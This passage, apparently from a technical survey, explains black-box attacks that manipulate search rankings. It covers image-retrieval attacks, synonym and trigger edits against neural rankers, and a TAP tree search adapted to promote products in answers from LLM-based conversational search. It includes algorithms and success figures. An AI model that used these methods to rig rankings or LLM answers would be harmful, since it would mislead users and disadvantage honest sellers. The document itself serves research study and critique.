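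Google tried again in August with a complaint that added its content licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). The judge dismissed that version on 9 November. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge did not declare scraping lawful. The judge gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint again. If it did not, the whole case would end with prejudice, meaning Google could not bring it again.

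Official access has been shrinking too. Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it would retire its Bing Search APIs, and its developer pages confirm that the public versions ended on 11 August. These included the visual search API on which Zhou and colleagues had tested their attack. Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs* (2025) mentions reports that large customers such as DuckDuckGo would keep their access. Microsoft referred other customers to a service that feeds Bing's web data into an LLM's answers, which returns prose instead of a ranked list.

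Google's Custom Search API is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027. Parallel (2026), which sells a competing product, says that Google steers customers towards a service covering up to 50 websites, and that a newer API for the full web is open only to partners.

### Guidance, leaks and court evidence

Attackers can also learn about a ranker without probing it. Google publishes a guide to its main ranking systems that lists several neural models and an analysis of links between pages. It also publishes the long manual that its human quality raters follow, although it says their ratings don't directly change any page's rank.

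Leaks have revealed more. In January 2023 someone posted about 45 gigabytes of source code from Yandex, the Russian search company, on a hacking forum. Yandex acknowledged that the code came from its internal repository but said it differed from the version in use. Search specialists found that the code listed 1,922 ranking factors, many marked as obsolete, and included preset weights for some. The trained models were almost entirely missing.

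In May 2024 the search marketers Rand Fishkin and Mike King publicised internal Google documentation that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. It describes 14,014 attributes that Google's systems can store, including several kinds of click count and a measure called "siteAuthority". It doesn't give the attributes' weights or show which ones the ranker uses. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and warned against drawing conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

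Evidence from the US government's antitrust case against Google is easier to interpret because it came from people who built the system. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified in 2023 that the engine narrows its index to a few hundred pages before running the models that need more computing power. One of these, RankBrain, adjusts only the top 20 or 30 results because running it on more would take too much computation. Another system, Navboost, uses 13 months of users' clicks. Notes of an interview with a Google engineer, released in 2025, describe a hand-built topicality score that combines the text of links to a page, the page's own text, and clicks.

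None of this amounts to a relevance score. A score depends on the value of each signal for a particular page and query, and on how the ranker combines those values. Suppose an attacker has learned that a ranker uses only text match and clicks, and even knows the values for two pages:

| Page | Text match | Clicks | Score if text counts 70%, clicks 30% | Score if text counts 40%, clicks 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
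| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

D wins under one set of weights and C under the other. In practice the attacker wouldn't know C's clicks either, and a modern ranker doesn't just add up its signals. A trained model might count clicks heavily for news searches and hardly at all for searches about kettles. So without the trained models that went with them, Yandex's preset weights are less useful than they look.

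A list of signals can still reduce the number of probes an attacker needs by suggesting which changes to try. It can also show the limits of an attack, because if links and clicks make up much of a page's score, rewording the page affects only the rest. Most text-ranking attacks in the research literature target models whose only inputs are the query and the document, so they address only one component of a search engine like Google.

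### Answers with citations

Google now answers many searches with generated text, and Beus notes that the traditional list of results moves further down the page or disappears. ChatGPT and Perplexity answer all searches with generated text. They turn the user's question into one or more searches, retrieve some pages, and have an LLM write an answer that cites a few of them.

Suppose the system's internal ranking for the kettle question is A, B, C, D, and the answer cites D and then A. Citations follow the order of the sentences they support, so citing D first doesn't show that D outranked A. Citing D but not B doesn't show that D outranked B either, because the model may have read B and left it out as redundant. If D is missing from the answer, its owner can't tell whether the search failed to find it, the re-ranker placed it too low, or the model read it and used other sources.

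A citation can reveal less than a rank position. Whether an answer cites D is a yes-or-no result worth at most one bit, compared with about 3.5 bits for a place in a visible top ten. If the system cites D in one answer out of ten, each probe yields 0.47 bits on average. Answers also vary between runs, so telling a 30% citation rate from a 40% rate takes about 350 runs of each version of the page, at the usual statistical thresholds of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

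Developers sometimes see more than users do. OpenAI's API can list every web address the model consulted, including those it didn't cite, so developers can tell whether a page is missing from an answer because the search didn't find it or because the model didn't cite it. Perplexity sells a separate search API that returns a ranked list of up to 20 pages, without scores, but that list may differ from the results the model received when it wrote a particular answer.

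Unlike a ranked list, the wording of an answer can show a page's owner which passage the model used. If the answer repeats a phrase from page D, the owner can rewrite the rest of the page to resemble the passage it came from. The wording doesn't reveal where D ranked.

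## How can an attacker search using rank changes alone?

An attacker who sees only the order can still search by trial and error. They change a photo or a page, send a probe, turn the returned list into a score, and use that score to choose the next change. Most small changes don't affect the order, so the attacker needs a score that reflects partial progress and must make changes large enough to alter it.

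### Scoring a list against a wanted order

Zhou and colleagues designed the Order Attack for an attacker who has no gradients or scores, sees only a truncated list and can make few probes. Scores would let the attacker measure how far each pair of products is from the wanted order, but with positions alone the attacker can still check which product in each pair comes first. Short-range Ranking Correlation ($\tau_S$) combines these checks into one number.

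The attacker picks $k$ products near the top of the list and decides what order they should appear in. Each pair of products then gets a value $s_{ij}$:

- +1 if both products are visible and in the wanted order
- −1 if both are visible and in the wrong order
- −1 if either product is missing from the visible range

The result is the average over all $k(k-1)/2$ pairs:

$$\tau_S = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

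A value of 1 means every pair is right, and 0 means half are. If all the chosen products are visible, $\tau_S$ equals Kendall's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two orderings agree.

Suppose the engine returns A, B, C and the attacker wants C, A, B:

| Returned list | C before A | C before B | A before B | $\tau_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 |
| A, C, B | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
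| C, A, B | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| A, B (C missing) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 |
| A (B and C missing) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When C overtakes B, the number rises even though C is still behind A, so the attacker can see partial progress. But the untouched list, where C needs to climb two places, gets the same −1/3 as a list where C has dropped out and could be anywhere below the visible range.

Losing a product lowers the maximum $\tau_S$ more when the attacker has chosen fewer products. If one of five disappears, four of the ten pairs count as wrong and $\tau_S$ can't exceed 0.2, whereas if one of 25 disappears, it can still reach 0.84.

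### Finding a direction

$\tau_S$ can take more values than a single rank position (11 for five products, 301 for 25), but it is still a step function with no gradient to follow. Zhou and colleagues therefore use two standard methods that estimate a direction from random trials, natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA).

Both methods use the average of $\tau_S$ over many randomly nudged copies of the photo. Suppose the photo is just short of the point where C overtakes B. Some nudges will carry it past that point and others won't. As the photo moves closer, more nudges carry it past, so the average rises gradually even though each list changes in jumps.

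One step of NES goes like this:

1. Make 50 copies of the current photo $x$, adding a different random nudge $u_i$ to the colour values of each.
2. Send all 50 as probes and compute $\tau_S$ for each returned list.
3. Multiply each nudge by its $\tau_S$ and average the results:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\tau_S(x+u_i)\,u_i$$

4. Move each colour value a fixed amount up or down, according to the sign of $\hat g$, and trim any total change larger than the limit $\epsilon$.

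For example, suppose a "photo" has only two colour values and the attacker sends two probes. The nudge $(1,-1)$ gives $\tau_S = 1/3$ and $(1,1)$ gives $-1/3$. The weighted average is $(0,-1/3)$, so the attacker lowers the second value and leaves the first alone. Both nudges raised the first value by the same amount, so that change can't explain why one list was better than the other.

SPSA differs from NES only in how it draws the nudges. NES draws them from a bell curve, while SPSA moves every colour value by the same amount, with an equal chance of up or down for each.

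The averaging resembles the one in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, except that $\tau_S$ gives each nudge a graded weight instead of a yes or no. Unlike the ranking-oracle methods, this attack doesn't need the ranker to compare the altered photos with each other.

If the nudges are too small, nearly all 50 lists are the same and the average points in a random direction. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, SPSA reached a $\tau_S$ of 0.322 with nudges of 1/255 and 0.407 with nudges of 2/255. The average also points in a random direction if the photo has changed so much that none of the chosen products is visible in the results, because every nearby photo then scores −1. Zhou and colleagues therefore always start from the unaltered photo, whereas some attacks on classifiers start from noise.

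Zhou and colleagues compared NES, which uses estimated directions, with random search, which tries independent random changes and keeps the best. For five products on Fashion-MNIST, with the full list visible and 1,000 probes, random search scored 0.309 (65% of pairs in the wanted order) and NES scored 0.416 (71%). Making no change gives 50% on average. NES needed only 100 probes to match the result random search reached with 1,000.

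The exact order is much harder to get. In 1,000 trials with five products and 50 visible results, SPSA produced it 106 times on Fashion-MNIST and 66 times on Stanford Online Products, a collection of photos from eBay listings. Successful trials took a little over 200 probes on average. Some trials may have failed because no query could produce the desired order, as in the example of three products along a straight line.

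### What truncation costs

Truncating the visible list hurt the attack most when the attacker tried to arrange many products. With 25 products from Stanford Online Products, an $\epsilon$ of 4/255 and 1,000 probes, NES reached 0.259 with the full list visible, 0.136 with 50 visible results and 0.027 with 25. The share of pairs in the right order fell from 63% to 57% and then 51%, barely better than leaving the photo alone. SPSA declined similarly, from 0.229 to 0.130 to 0.025.

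When the full list is visible, $\tau_S$ does not penalize the search for pushing all 25 products down together. NES did this, moving their average rank from 13 to about 52, past the end of a 50-result page. When fewer results are visible, the attacker has to rearrange the products while keeping them near the top. Five products are easier to keep in view. NES scored 0.283 for five products with either the whole list or the top 50 visible, and its score halved to 0.139 only when just the top five were visible.

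Allowing larger changes made the results worse. For 25 products and 50 visible results, raising the limit $\epsilon$ from 2/255 to 16/255 cut the score for NES from 0.211 to 0.013, and for SPSA only from 0.125 to 0.103. The best achievable result can't have got worse, because every change that fits the smaller limit also fits the larger one. NES presumably moved so far that the products dropped out of the visible results, which left little information for bringing them back.

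### Tests on JD SnapShop and Bing

On JD SnapShop, Zhou and colleagues searched with a photo of traditional Chinese clothing. They tried to keep the first product in place and reverse the next four, turning A, B, C, D, E into A, E, D, C, B. Four of the ten product pairs were already in the target order, giving a $\tau_S$ of −0.2. SPSA produced the target order exactly after 200 probes, or about four steps of 50, without changing any colour value by more than 1/255. The attack took around 170 seconds.

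The five products did not stay next to each other. After the attack, a duplicate listing in seventh place scored slightly higher than product B, so B, which had been second, must have fallen to eighth or lower.

This was one chosen example. Zhou and colleagues also ran a broader test with random photos, random target orders and 100 probes per attack:

| Service | Products to arrange | Attacks | Average $\tau_S$ | Pairs in the wanted order |
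|---|---|---|---|---|
| JD SnapShop | 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 70% |
| JD SnapShop | 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 59% |
| JD SnapShop | 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 52% |
| Bing Visual Search | 5 | 105 | 0.452 | 73% |
| Bing Visual Search | 10 | 95 | 0.152 | 58% |
| Bing Visual Search | 25 | 93 | 0.001 | 50% |

The attack clearly works for five products and does little or nothing for 25. With no attack, random target orders for 25 products would give an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.143. The Bing attacks gave 0.001 and 0.141, so they look the same as no attack. JD's 0.039 is probably more than luck, but the effect is tiny. At 50 probes a step, 100 probes allow only two steps, so an attacker who used more probes might do somewhat better.

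The two services also reacted differently to the size of the change. Bing barely responded to changes of 1/255, perhaps because it processes uploaded photos differently, so Zhou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 on Bing.

### Replacing the whole list

Some attackers only want to get rid of the original results and don't care what replaces them. *QAIR* gives the example of someone trying to get a copied graphic design past a system that searches for matching originals. The paper's attack succeeds when the new top $K$ shares no images with the old one.

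The simplest measure of progress is the number of original images left in the top $K$, but it ignores where they are. *QAIR* instead gives each position a weight that roughly halves with each place down the list:

$$\omega_i=\frac{2^{K-i}-1}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}\left(2^{K-m}-1\right)}$$

If the image that used to be in place $i$ is now in place $j$, it adds $\omega_i\omega_j$ to the loss, the number that the attacker tries to reduce. An image that has left the top $K$ adds nothing. For $K=3$ the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which gives these results for an original list of $a_1, a_2, a_3$:

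| New top three | Originals left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1, a_2, a_3$ | 3 | 0.625 |
| $a_1$, new, new | 1 | 0.5625 |
| $a_3, a_2, a_1$ | 3 | 0.0625 |
| $a_3$, new, new | 1 | 0 |

Reversing the list leaves the count unchanged but lowers the weighted loss by 90%. Because the last original image has a weight of zero, the loss can reach zero while that image is still on the page. The attacker therefore has to check the overlap as well.

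*QAIR* uses a surrogate model to choose a direction. The attacker takes a trial step in that direction and measures the loss. If the loss falls, the attacker moves the photo that way, and if it rises, the opposite way. If the loss doesn't change, the attacker doubles the size of the trial step to try to get past the flat part of the step function.

*QAIR* tested this on three image collections, with $K=16$ and at most 200 probes per photo. Its attack succeeded on 69% of bird photos (using 93 probes on average), 90% of eBay product photos (35 probes) and 92% of photos from a clothing shop (35 probes). *HopSkipJumpAttack*, a classifier attack adapted to this task, succeeded on 0%, 42% and 47% respectively, with up to 10,000 probes.

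Both parts of the method raised the success rate. On the bird photos, random directions with the simple count succeeded 1% of the time. Adding the surrogate raised this to 37%, and switching to the weighted loss raised it to 69%. Building the surrogate took 1,111 probes. That is about one extra probe per photo for someone attacking 1,000 photos, but an attacker with a single photo would need all 1,111 for that photo.

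On Bing Visual Search, *QAIR* replaced the entire top 100 for 98% of 1,000 test photos, using 33 probes on average. In this test its surrogate was a publicly available image network, so it didn't need the extra 1,111 probes. It also allowed each colour value to change by a tenth of its full range, about three times Zhou and colleagues' limit on Bing.

The 98% figure overstates how often a user would notice anything wrong. Bing had thousands of similar pictures for many photos, so an attack could replace the top 100 results with 100 other pictures of the same thing. *QAIR* shows examples of this. It also notes that Bing updated its engine often, so an altered photo might stop working within days.

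*DAIR* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) has the same goal. It replaces the jumpy measure of success with a smoothed utility function to give an optimiser a slope to follow. Smoothing generally means scoring a photo by the average result of slightly altered versions of it, as NES does. *DAIR* also uses a surrogate to decide which changes to try. The attack worked on Bing Visual Search and the face-search service Face++ with several hundred probes, many more than *QAIR*'s 33. But the two papers limit changes to the photo in different ways, so the counts don't show which method is more efficient.

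### Why is disrupting a list easier than imposing an order?

An attacker who wants to disrupt a list has far more ways to succeed than one who wants to impose a particular order. Disruption succeeds with any list that omits the original results, whereas an Order Attack on five products succeeds with only one of 120 possible orders, and all five products must stay visible. In the ranker's vector space, a disruptive query can leave its original neighbourhood in any direction, but a query that imposes an order has to land in one particular region, which may be tiny or may not exist.

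Large changes to the photo also help an attacker who wants to remove products from the top results, but hurt one who wants to arrange them in a chosen order. When Zhou and colleagues added random noise of up to 16/255 to photos on JD SnapShop, almost all the products they were trying to arrange disappeared from the top 50. This gives the Order Attack a $\tau_S$ close to −1, the worst possible score. The same noise would have nearly completed a removal attack without using any feedback.

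A surrogate is probably also more useful for disrupting a ranking than for setting an exact order. *QAIR*'s surrogate only has to suggest changes that move an image away from its current neighbours, and those changes may be roughly similar across networks. Fine ordering differs between networks. Zhou and colleagues' Order Attack photos scored between 0.268 and 0.412 on the network they were made for, but between −0.014 and 0.020 on other networks, including copies of the same design trained from a different random start.

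Promoting a single page is somewhere in between. Many different lists would satisfy the attacker, but the page has to move up past particular competitors.

### Editing text towards the pages above it

Text doesn't allow the tiny random changes that NES needs, so text attacks try whole edits and use the returned ranks to choose between them. One of the simplest is the rank-only attack by Tang and colleagues in *GraphRAG-LTM*, which replaces words in the question with synonyms. Each original passage contributes $K - \text{rank} + 1$ to a weighted total, so with ten visible results first place counts 10 and tenth place counts 1. The attacker keeps a swap only if the total falls, and stops after a set number of swaps or when no synonym lowers it. Because the total covers several passages, it should change more often than the rank of one page.

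Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, use an LLM to promote a page, with higher-ranked pages as models to copy from. They call these pages anchor documents. Each round has four stages:

1. Draw 20 candidate anchors from the pages above the target document, favouring those near the top.
2. Have the LLM read the title and first three sentences of each and choose the five most useful.
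3. For each of the five, have the LLM work some of the anchor's key phrases into the target document, producing five edited versions.
4. Check the rank of each version and keep the best one for the next round.

The rank gap determines how many words the LLM may change. With a total budget of 25 words, the allowance is

$$25\times\frac{\text{current rank of target}-\text{rank of anchor}}{\text{original rank of target}}.$$

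To move a page from 80th place to an anchor in 20th, the attacker can change about 19 words. If that works and the next anchor is in fifth place, the attacker can change about five more. The edits therefore get smaller as the page rises. The attack runs for five rounds and tests five versions of the page in each, for 25 probes in total.

In one example, a page about the locations of headaches ranked 98th for a query about medication for tension headaches. The LLM added phrases such as "drug-based strategies" and "that requires specific treatments", and the page rose to second. The edits made the page sound more relevant but added no useful information about medication.

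Liu and colleagues tested the attack with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of web pages and search queries. Against RankLLM, a re-ranker trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings, 96% of pages from the bottom of a 100-page list rose, and 32% reached the top ten. All pages that started between 30th and 60th rose, and 88% of them reached the top ten.

An attacker can achieve some of this success without rank feedback. When the researchers replaced random words with words from the query, 90% of the bottom pages rose and 20% reached the top ten, though such pages are easier to spot as spam. Liu and colleagues tested versions of their method with a fixed choice of anchors or a fixed number of words per round, but not a version without the rank checks, so it isn't clear how much the feedback adds.

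The paper's average gains also look unreliable. Against a ranker based on BERT, an older language model, pages starting between 30th and 60th reportedly rose 44.5 places on average. If their starting ranks were spread evenly, the average start was 45 and the average finish would be 0.5, but the best possible rank is 1. The percentages above don't have this problem.

### Searching a tree of LLM-written additions

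*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), originally designed to make LLMs break their safety rules, to promote products in answers written by an LLM. A second LLM writes and improves a short passage that the attacker adds to one product's web page.

Pfrommer and colleagues rank products by the order in which the answer mentions them. With eight products, the first mentioned gets 8 points, the second gets 7, and any product left out gets 0. The same question can produce different answers, so the attacker tries to raise a product's average score.

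The attacker can use a tree search. An LLM writes several passages, and the attacker tests each one on the target system. The attacker discards the weaker passages and gives the rest back to the LLM, along with their results, to write new variations. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) test each passage with the products listed in two random orders and average the target's rank. They keep the best five passages at each level and go up to five levels deep. A search took 74 calls to the ranker on average.

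*StealthRank* (2025) reports that in its own tests of TAP with eight products, the search ends when the product's average score over two runs exceeds 7 points. The product therefore has to rank first in one run and at least second in the other.

*GEO-Bench* isolates the value of feedback by comparing TAP with the same LLM writing a single passage without seeing any ranks. The LLM without feedback achieved less than a third of TAP's average gain.

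Two runs per passage is still a noisy test, because an LLM's ranking can depend heavily on the order in which it reads the candidates. *Ranked by Position* (2026) measured this in LLM-based recommenders by shuffling the input up to 50 times and keeping the order that suited the target best. On film recommendations, this raised the target by 3.34 places on average and put it in the top five in 27% of cases, without editing any text. A seller usually can't control the input order, but one who tests many passages and keeps the best result will partly be selecting passages that happened to be tested in a favorable order. *GEO-Bench* guards against this in its final evaluation by taking the median rank over ten new orders.

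Luck also matters when researchers report the best rank an attack reached at any point. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) reports the best rank from up to 20 rounds of LLM-written edits. If an unedited product came first in 10% of answers by chance, it would come first at least once in 20 independent answers 88% of the time. A high success rate on this measure may therefore not mean that the final text works reliably.

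Truncation hurts TAP as well. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested seven attacks on systems in which a re-ranker orders ten documents and passes only the top five to the LLM that writes the answer. TAP often raised the target document only to sixth through tenth place, so the document did not reach the LLM. Truncation reduced TAP's success in the final answer by 17%, the largest drop among the seven attacks.

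### Is repeated access too expensive?

A common objection to all these attacks is that they need repeated access to the system. Zhou and colleagues themselves note that a service may treat a burst of searches as an attack. The number of probes varies a good deal, and so does what each one involves:

| Attack | Probes | What one probe involves |
|---|---|---|
| Order Attack, the JD example | 200 | Submitting an altered photo |
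| *QAIR* on Bing | 33 on average | Submitting an altered photo |
| *DAIR* on Bing and Face++ | Several hundred | Submitting an altered photo |
| *Attack-in-the-Chain* | 25 | Getting a new rank for an edited page |
| TAP in *GEO-Bench* | 74 on average | Getting a new ranking with an edited description |

The objection is fairly weak for the image attacks. The JD example took less than three minutes, and most of the benefit comes from the first probes. On Fashion-MNIST, NES reached 0.309 with 100 probes, 0.416 with 1,000 and only 0.438 with 10,000. Raising the maximum from 200 probes to 1,000 increased *QAIR*'s success on bird photos only from 69% to 73%. Cutting an attacker from 1,000 probes to 100 would therefore remove only about a quarter of what NES gained.

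The objection is stronger for web pages, even though *Attack-in-the-Chain* needs the fewest probes. Liu and colleagues report that *PRADA* used 218 probes per attack in their tests and argue that 25 would attract less suspicion, but they did not test whether a search company would notice either number. More importantly, they could submit each edited page directly to the ranker and see its new position. The owner of a live page would have to wait for the search engine to index each version, up to 25 times.

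## How can ranked lists train a substitute ranker or an attack model?

An attacker can collect ranked lists and use them as training data, usually for a surrogate model whose scores and gradients the attacker can read. The lists come from ordinary searches, so the attacker doesn't have to edit a page or wait for the engine to index it. A newer approach skips the surrogate and trains an LLM to write the attack text, using the rank changes from earlier attempts.

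### Turning a list into training pairs

The kettle list A, B, C, D contains no scores, but it settles six comparisons, from "A above B" to "C above D". To train a surrogate, the attacker has it score the four pages and penalises it for every pair it gets wrong or only narrowly right. A common penalty is the hinge loss. If page $i$ ranks above page $j$ in the real list, and $f_s$ is the surrogate's score, the loss for that pair is

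$$\max\bigl(0,\ \beta - f_s(q,i) + f_s(q,j)\bigr).$$

The margin $\beta$ is usually 1. The loss is zero when page $i$ leads by at least $\beta$, and otherwise it equals $\beta$ minus the lead.

Suppose a half-trained surrogate scores A at 2.0, B at 2.6, C at 0.5 and D at 1.8 (invented numbers):

| Pair from the real list | Surrogate's lead for the higher page | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | −0.6 | 1.6 |
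| A above C | 1.5 | 0 |
| A above D | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B above C | 2.1 | 0 |
| B above D | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C above D | −1.3 | 2.3 |

The total loss is 4.9. Each pair with a loss pushes the higher-ranked page's score up and the lower-ranked page's score down by the same amount. A is pushed up twice, C is pushed up once, and D is pushed down three times. B is pushed once each way, so its score stays the same. If each push changes a score by 0.2, the scores of A, B, C and D become 2.4, 2.6, 0.7 and 1.2, and the total loss drops to 2.7. A and B are still in the wrong order, as are C and D, but both gaps have shrunk.

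The surrogate could finish training with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 when the real scores were 8.9, 8.6, 6.1 and 6.0. It would have the right order and zero loss, but the wrong gaps between scores.

In practice, training adjusts the network's weights instead of the individual scores, so training on one list also changes how the surrogate scores other pages and queries. The surrogate is useful because, after thousands of lists, it can score an edited page that the real engine has never seen.

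### PRADA: a surrogate plus rank checks

To train its surrogate, PRADA treats the first of the 100 documents ranked for a query as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant. It therefore uses only 99 of the list's 4,950 pairs. For the kettle list, it would keep the three pairs that include A and ignore the order of B, C and D. Wu and colleagues chose this split because most queries in MS MARCO, their test collection, have only one document marked as relevant.

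Once the surrogate is ready, an attack on one document $d$ goes like this:

1. Replace the rank with a smooth goal. PRADA adds up the hinge losses between the edited target and every other document $d'$ in the list, using the surrogate's scores:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{d' \neq d} \max\bigl(0,\ \beta - f_s(q, d+p) + f_s(q,d')\bigr)$$

2. Find the influential words. The surrogate represents each word as a vector, and PRADA computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each vector. A long gradient means that changing the word would change the loss a lot. PRADA keeps the top 50 words in a document, or the top 20 in a short passage.
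3. Move the vectors of those words in the direction that lowers the loss, in three steps. The vectors usually end up at points that match no real word.
4. Go through the words one at a time. For each, PRADA lists synonyms and picks the one whose vector is closest to the moved vector. It then swaps the synonym in and checks the page's real rank. If the rank has improved by at least one place, the swap stays, and if not, the original word returns.

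The only probes in the attack itself are the rank checks in step 4, at most 50 for a document and 20 for a passage. On a live engine, each check would have to wait until the edited page was indexed. *Attack-in-the-Chain* reports 218 probes per attack, which is above these limits, perhaps because that figure includes a share of the lists used for training.

Wu and colleagues tested PRADA on 200 queries with nine targets each, one from each block of ten places between 11th and 100th. On full documents, 96.7% of the targets rose, and PRADA changed 4.0% of the words. Simpler attacks that replaced 50 words changed 13.0%, so PRADA probably replaced about 15. If so, most of the rank checks led to no lasting change.

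On passages, 91.4% of the targets rose with 7.8% of the words changed. A much cruder method, overwriting part of the passage with repeated query terms, raised 99.5% of passages but changed 24.0% of the words. On documents, the cruder method raised 93.1%.

PRADA's advantage is that its edits are harder to notice. Human raters judged 85% of its documents to be unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of those with repeated terms. In one example, PRADA raised a page about Japan's government from 60th to 35th for the odd query "government does do", while repeating the query terms raised it to 38th. PRADA replaced "today" with "currently" and "useful" with "helpful", but it also changed "it awards the vote" to "he awards the vote".

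### Which part of PRADA does the work?

Wu and colleagues removed parts of PRADA and measured how many targets still rose:

| Version | Documents | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Full PRADA | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random choice of words | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Random movement of the vectors | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| No replacement stage | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| Random movement and no replacement stage | 5.8% | 10.6% |

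The surrogate's gradient contains useful information. Without the replacement stage, following the gradient raised 39.6% of documents, while moving in a random direction raised only 5.8%. But the full attack barely depends on the gradient. With random movement, step 4 in effect picks an arbitrary synonym for each influential word and keeps it if the rank improves, and this still worked on 94.7% of documents. Using the surrogate to choose the words helped more, adding about ten percentage points.

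Removing the replacement stage lowers success from 96.7% to 39.6%, but it removes both the rank checks and the synonym limits. The reduced version replaces every influential word with whatever word is closest to the moved vector, whether or not it makes sense, and keeps all the replacements. Some of the drop could therefore come from poor word choices rather than the loss of rank feedback. A test that kept the synonyms but accepted every swap without checking would isolate the value of rank feedback, but the paper has no such test.

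The measure of success also favours rank checks. With these checks, PRADA undoes every harmful swap, so a page can't end up lower than it started. The attack then succeeds if just one of up to 50 swaps raises the page a single place. I therefore think the 94.7% shows that arbitrary synonyms and rank checks can usually move a page a little, but not that they can move it far.

### PAT: imitate the ranker, then attack the imitation

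PAT (Pairwise Anchor-based Trigger) relies much more on its surrogate because it doesn't check ranks while writing the attack. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) use the ranked lists only to train the surrogate. They then attack the surrogate and rely on the attack transferring to the real ranker.

PAT draws about 400 pairs from each list. It takes the top 25 passages and four others chosen at random from lower down, which gives 300 pairs within the top 25 and 100 pairs between a top passage and a lower one. With 6,980 queries, this makes about 2.8 million pairs. Using about 1,000 pairs per query did not consistently improve results, perhaps because many of the extra pairs were too easy.

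PAT's loss for each pair amounts to

$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},$$

where $m$ is the surrogate's lead for the higher passage. In the kettle example, the wrong pair "A above B" has a lead of −0.6 and a loss of 1.04, while the correct pair "A above C" has a lead of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. Unlike the hinge loss, this loss never reaches zero, so even correct pairs keep pushing the scores apart slightly.

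Liu and colleagues imitated two rankers, MiniLM and BERT-Large. The MiniLM surrogate shared 77% of its top ten passages with MiniLM. They compare this with the 75.3% overlap between two copies of one ranker trained from different random seeds. By that comparison, the surrogate would be about as close to MiniLM as a retrained copy. But they also describe the 75.3% as the overlap between one of their own rankers and BERT-Large, so the comparison may not mean much.

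A better comparison is with a surrogate trained to imitate a different ranker. The BERT-Large surrogate shared 68.4% of its top ten with MiniLM, so training on MiniLM's own lists added only about nine points. When BERT-Large was the target, its own surrogate shared 71.3% and the MiniLM surrogate shared 68.6%, a gain of only 2.7 points. Much of the overlap seems to occur because competent rankers tend to agree about which passages are relevant.

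The attack adds a six-word phrase, called a trigger, to the front of the target passage. PAT builds it word by word:

1. A language model proposes likely next words.
2. PAT uses the surrogate's gradient to favour words that would help the target beat the "anchor", which is the text of the top three passages joined together.
3. It scores each extended phrase for relevance to the query, fluency, and how naturally it goes with the passage.
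4. It keeps the ten best phrases and extends each of them by another word.

Liu and colleagues tried this on the five lowest passages out of 1,000 for each of 100 queries. These results are for the version with its limits on unnatural text:

| Ranker | Passages that rose | Into the top 100 | Into the top 20 | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 93.8% | 21.6% | 7.2% | 417 places |
| MiniLM | 92.2% | 15.2% | 4.6% | 373 places |

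The paper's introduction gives higher figures, with nearly 98% of passages rising and nearly 40% reaching the top 100. These figures match the versions without the limits, but human raters nearly always noticed the triggers from those versions. Raters accepted 70% of the triggers from the full version.

One passage, about the cost of the French and Indian War, ranked 998th for the query "what type of eruption does pavolf have", probably because it contains the phrase "eruption into a worldwide conflict". The trigger "is known as torvolf" moved it to 65th, and the unrestricted version's trigger, "this type known protovolf", moved it to 14th. "Torvolf" isn't a word, but its resemblance to "pavolf" may have been enough to raise the passage's rank.

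Imitating the target ranker helped the attack. When Liu and colleagues attacked MiniLM with triggers written using its surrogate, 10.2% of passages reached the top 50, compared with 2.4% when they used a ranker trained only on public MS MARCO data. The MiniLM surrogate's triggers put 15.2% of passages in the top 100, compared with 6.0% for the BERT-Large surrogate's. A few more percentage points of overlap between the surrogate's top ten and the target's can apparently make a large difference to how well triggers transfer.

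### What does a surrogate need besides ranks?

To train a surrogate, the attacker needs both an ordered list of web addresses and the text of every page in the training pairs, in roughly the form the ranker reads. For public web pages, downloading them is mostly enough, though the ranker may read only part of a page or use information that isn't on it. PAT also needs lists that extend well past the first ten results. A list of ten gives only 45 pairs, so collecting 2.8 million pairs would take about 62,000 lists instead of 6,980.

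Training the surrogate on related data first also helps. Liu and colleagues assume that an attacker might obtain a small part of the real ranker's training data. A surrogate first trained on such data had a 77.2% overlap with MiniLM. They also tested a more realistic alternative, in which the surrogate first learned from Natural Questions, a public collection of Google questions and Wikipedia passages, and the overlap was 77.0%. With no earlier training on ranking, it was 70.9%.

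These experiments are still quite favourable to the attacker. PRADA's surrogate and the ranker it imitates are both versions of BERT. PAT's training queries come from MS MARCO, as does the real rankers' training data. In both papers, the surrogate has the same inputs as the real ranker. A surrogate for a commercial engine could easily misattribute the effects of clicks, links and business rules to the wording.

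### One edit for a whole topic

A surrogate can also replace rank as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Liu and colleagues used one this way in RELEVANT, their method for a task they call TARA, which is to raise one page for a group of related queries. RELEVANT trains a PRADA-style surrogate and then edits the page one step at a time, either adding a word to a five-word trigger or replacing one of up to 50 words with a synonym.

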